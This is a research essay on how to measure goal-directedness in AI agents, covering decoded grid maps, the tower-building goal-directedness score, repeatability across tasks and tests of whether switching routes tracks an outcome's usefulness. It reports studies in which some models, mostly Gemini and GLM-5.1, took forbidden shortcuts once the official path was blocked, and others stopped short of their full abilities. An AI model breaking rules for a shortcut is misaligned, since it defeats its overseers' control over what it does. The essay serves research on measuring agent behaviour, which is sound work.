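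Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a wrong map. But false beliefs probably caused fewer than 57.9 percent of the errors. In open space, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The classifiers also identified only about 70 percent of squares correctly, so the decoded map may differ from the one the model used. And when the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it is unclear whether the decoded map guides its moves.

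The experimenter can correct an agent's mistaken belief about a route. If a locksmith thought a window was painted shut, and lifts it out once the experimenter tells her it isn't, then her mistaken belief explains why she hadn't tried it before.

### The closest precedent

Everitt and colleagues also had to separate drive from skill. They place a model's actual performance on a scale between random choice and full use of its abilities:

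goal-directedness = (P − R)/(F − R)

P is the model's average performance, R is the average for random choices, and F is what the model would achieve if it fully used the abilities it showed in separate, smaller tasks. As with the corrected score for routes, 0 is chance and 1 is the most the model could have done, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged what the model could do.

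In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model can measure each one as often as it likes, but a typical reading is off by about a tenth of the block's height. To estimate F, the researchers first give the model the smaller task of estimating the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors like these to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seem tallest.

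With five blocks, random towers average 15 centimeters and perfect ones average 17.5. Suppose a model measuring as carefully as it can would still make enough errors to lower its average to 17.3, but its actual towers average 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) = 0.65.

The other three tasks are about building two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only has to name the best division of the blocks. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions are replaced with random ones and a fifth of the replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the third, the model also has to measure the blocks, because it isn't told their heights.

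Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Its towers were not the best it could have built. Longer conversations didn't explain the drop in performance.

No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The goal-directedness score also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose which towers to build, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

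The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also kept roughly that order in a test where a tower collapsed at a set height and each model could rebuild it or give up.

In the measuring task, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The encouraging prompt improved its towers and the discouraging one made them worse, especially with five blocks, but even with encouragement it fell well short of using its full abilities.

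These results depend on several assumptions, most of which the researchers state themselves:

- The model understands how the smaller tasks fit together. The logs suggest that it nearly always did, although some models needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best.
- A small task takes less drive than a large one. If a model slacks off in the small tasks too, F will be too low and the model will look more goal-directed than it is.
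- Goal-directedness is a lasting property of a model, so a few tasks can reveal it.
- The prompt states the goal that matters. The score says nothing about other goals a model may have acquired in training.

The researchers queried the eight models in the spring of 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. No one appears to have published a replication with newer models. The researchers also left out reasoning models because these often invented the replies they were supposed to receive.

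Wang and Xu's scripts show a similar gap in 2026 models. When a model shows an ability in a small task but doesn't use it in a larger one, Everitt and colleagues would call this a lack of goal-directedness, whereas Wang and Xu call it a limit of capability. Wang and Xu have some support for their reading, because training a Qwen model on the abstract problem improved its choices on that problem, even with new wording, but not in scripts. Experimenters can't tell from a gap between two tasks which reading is right unless they also vary how much the outcome matters.

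### What carries over to route counts

Both methods compare an agent's behavior with what the same agent could have done, and both depend on separate tests of ability. Route probes also assume that small tasks take less drive. The agent also has to know that every route leads to the outcome. A model that can restore a backup when told to may not realize that doing so would bring back the lost file.

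Measuring the blocks also differs from trying alternative routes because an extra measurement nearly always helps a little, whereas another route helps only after one has failed. The drop in measurements therefore shows that models stop early in routine work, but it is little evidence of how they respond to an obstacle. The collapsing tower is closer to a blocked route, but rebuilding it is a retry, so a model could score well there without ever trying a second route.

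The researchers also left out runs that a model hadn't finished within a reasonable limit, usually about 100 steps. A study of routes should keep them, because they may include agents that repeatedly try a blocked route.

### Does the residual recur across tasks?

If a residual reflects a lasting tendency to pursue outcomes, an agent that switches readily in one task should do so in others. *Repeatability* measures this. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

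repeatability = variance between individuals/(variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Suppose ten models each have an agent term for several tasks. If the variance between models is 0.3 and the variance across tasks within each model is 0.7, repeatability is 0.30.

McCune and colleagues calculated repeatability for their grackles. In one task, a grackle learned which of two colored tubes held food, until it chose correctly in 17 of 20 trials. The researchers then moved the food to the other tube and counted how many trials the bird needed to reach the same standard again. Nine birds each did this six to eleven times. Repeatability was 0.13, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.43. Birds that chose at random would seldom have produced a value that high (p = 0.003).

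The researchers then compared how long 15 birds took to switch to a tube of another color in the tube task with how long they took to try a new opening on two puzzle boxes, one plastic and one wooden. Repeatability across these tasks was 0.36, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.64. Surprisingly, the birds seemed more consistent across different tasks than within one. The researchers suggest that the food, which the birds could see in the boxes but not in the tubes, may have encouraged them to give up a method that no longer worked. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference may also be due to chance.

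Repeatability shows that some trait of the birds is stable, but not which one. In earlier work, the grackles that switched their color choice more quickly were also better at holding back from an unrewarded choice, so the stable trait could be self-control. McCune and colleagues also cite a study in which persistence and motivation, but not problem-solving ability, predicted which pheasants solved a set of puzzles.

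The test is easier to run on AI agents, but it is also easier for them to pass. A model doesn't change between trials, so its scores on a single task will usually repeat. Only a comparison across different tasks is informative, and those tasks should have little in common. Everitt and colleagues found encouragingly similar rankings across tasks, but all their tasks used the same blocks and shared several steps. Routines can also be stable. When Ye repeated the tool experiment with different software running the agents, DeepSeek again stuck to its first choice and GPT-5.5 again called extra groups alongside the working one. A residual probably isn't a general drive if it fails to recur, and it may be a habit even if it recurs.

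### Does it follow the usefulness of the outcome?

A habit should depend much less than a drive on whether the outcome is still worth having, so this test is the most informative of the three. The best recent evidence comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had eight versions, all with an official way to finish and a shortcut, which broke a rule in most versions. Every model attempted each version three times, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1 percent).

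| Version | Shortcut | Official path | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden, useful | Open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Task described as critical | Forbidden, useful | Open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Shortcut permitted | Permitted, useful | Open | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but no help | Permitted, useless | Open | 1 (0.5%) |
| Official path blocked | Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

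(The counts for the three middle rows follow from the differences the researchers report.)

Blocking the official path raised the use of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. The two versions with a permitted shortcut provide a cleaner comparison, because they differed only in whether the shortcut helped with the task. Models used it 7.6 points less often when it didn't help. If they had taken shortcuts out of habit or curiosity, this difference should have mattered less.

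Describing the task as critical was supposed to make the outcome matter more, but it had no effect. This seems to be only weak evidence against a drive, because the official path was open in that version and the models had little need for the shortcut. Whenever the official path was open, they finished the task in 98.9 percent of valid runs. The study didn't combine high stakes with a blocked path, which is where extra drive would be most likely to show.

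This study also falls short of the test that route counts need, because its permitted versions varied whether a *route* helped to bring about the outcome but not whether the *outcome* was worth anything. An agent that avoids useless routes can tell which routes work, but it might try just as hard for an outcome that nobody wants.

The study also shows how easily compliance can look like weak pursuit of a goal. In one blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported what remained to be done and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the forbidden shortcut and finished. An experimenter who counted the shortcut as an available route would conclude that GPT-5.5 had less drive, though it may only have been more inclined to follow the rule. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none.

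In a follow-up on three of the blocked tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did offering an approved way to report the obstacle. Neither change made the outcome less useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results show how models behave, not what their underlying goals are.

The experimenter can apply the test to routes by running the same blocked trials with a useful outcome and with a worthless one. Suppose two agents are each recovering a lost file, and both switch routes after 80 percent of blocks. In other trials, each agent reads a message from the file's owner saying that she has found a copy and no longer needs the lost one. The first agent switches after 10 percent of blocks in these trials, and the second after 75 percent. Both had the same residual in the ordinary trials, but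 habit explains most of the second agent's switching.

The message should come from the person who asked for the file, because otherwise an agent may carry on out of obedience to the original request. It should also state a fact about the file, because a prompt such as "your answer doesn't matter" can sound like a request to do less work. The drop that Everitt and colleagues saw may therefore have been compliance too.

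The experimenter may also have named the wrong outcome as the agent's goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that behavioral measures have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified. If a locksmith stops working on her door as soon as a neighbor invites her in, she may have wanted to be warm more than to be home.

Asking the agent may help a little. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and that higher ratings were associated with more effort and better performance. But a model might give higher ratings to tasks it is good at, in which case the ratings would again reflect skill.

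### Does it stay flat when irrelevant skills are added?

Suppose an agent that recovers lost files also gets a translation tool. The tool can't recover files, so K stays the same, and the agent term should too. If the term falls, the extra tool may be distracting the agent or making the useful tools harder to find. If the raw count rises, the judges have probably counted an irrelevant action as a route.

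An object that serves no purpose can change what an agent does. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. When a grid had two equally short paths to the goal and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key present and 75.5 percent without it. The researchers suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

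The description of a new tool also affects how agents use the tools they have. In another experiment, Ye gave agents five groups of tools for online storage and changed only how the descriptions related the groups to one another. GPT-5.5 called all five groups in a typical turn when they were described as parts of one service, but only 1.15 on average when they were described as rival providers. Across all the models and two kinds of task, agents called fewer groups per turn with the rival descriptions in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. Descriptions of added tools should therefore leave out how those tools relate to the existing ones.

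The experimenter should include two comparison conditions. In one, the agent gets a block of irrelevant text as long as the new tool's description, which shows whether a longer prompt alone changes its behavior. In the other, it gets a tool that does open a new route to the file. If that route is about as good as the others, adding the tool should raise the number of routes tried in long trials and leave the agent term roughly unchanged. If the number doesn't rise, the trial may be too insensitive for a finding of no change to be informative.

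### Two readings of a stable residual

Suppose an agent switches routes more readily than its skills predict, does so across very different tasks, stops when the outcome becomes worthless, and is unaffected by irrelevant tools. It is fair to say that this agent tends to want the outcomes it works toward, in Soares's behaviorist sense of "want". Goal realists and goal reductionists could both accept this and still disagree about what the residual measures.

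A realist would take the residual as a measure of a state inside the agent that represents the outcome and drives the choice of routes. The realist would expect this state to keep working in unfamiliar situations. Researchers might also be able to locate and weaken it, which should reduce switching between routes in every task at once.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* takes a reductionist view, which would predict many separate habits. On this view, the agent checks its permissions after one kind of error, looks for a backup after another, and stops when someone says the job is done. Training rewarded all of these habits, so together they produce a similar residual in many tasks. A reductionist could also explain sensitivity to usefulness, because an agent can learn case by case to stop when nobody needs the result.

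The two views differ most clearly in their predictions for tasks unlike anything in the agent's training. Suppose the agent's term is 1 above average on ten kinds of office work, and the experimenter then probes and blocks its routes in an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The realist expects the term to stay about 1 above average, while the reductionist expects it to fall toward the average because few of the agent's habits apply to the puzzle.

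If the term fell, it would be awkward for the realist, who could still reply that the agent hadn't properly understood what the puzzle was for. If the term stayed near 1, the reductionist could propose one more habit, general enough to apply to any obstacle on the way to any outcome. But an agent with that habit would behave almost exactly like one with a goal, so the trials would no longer be evidence for one view over the other.
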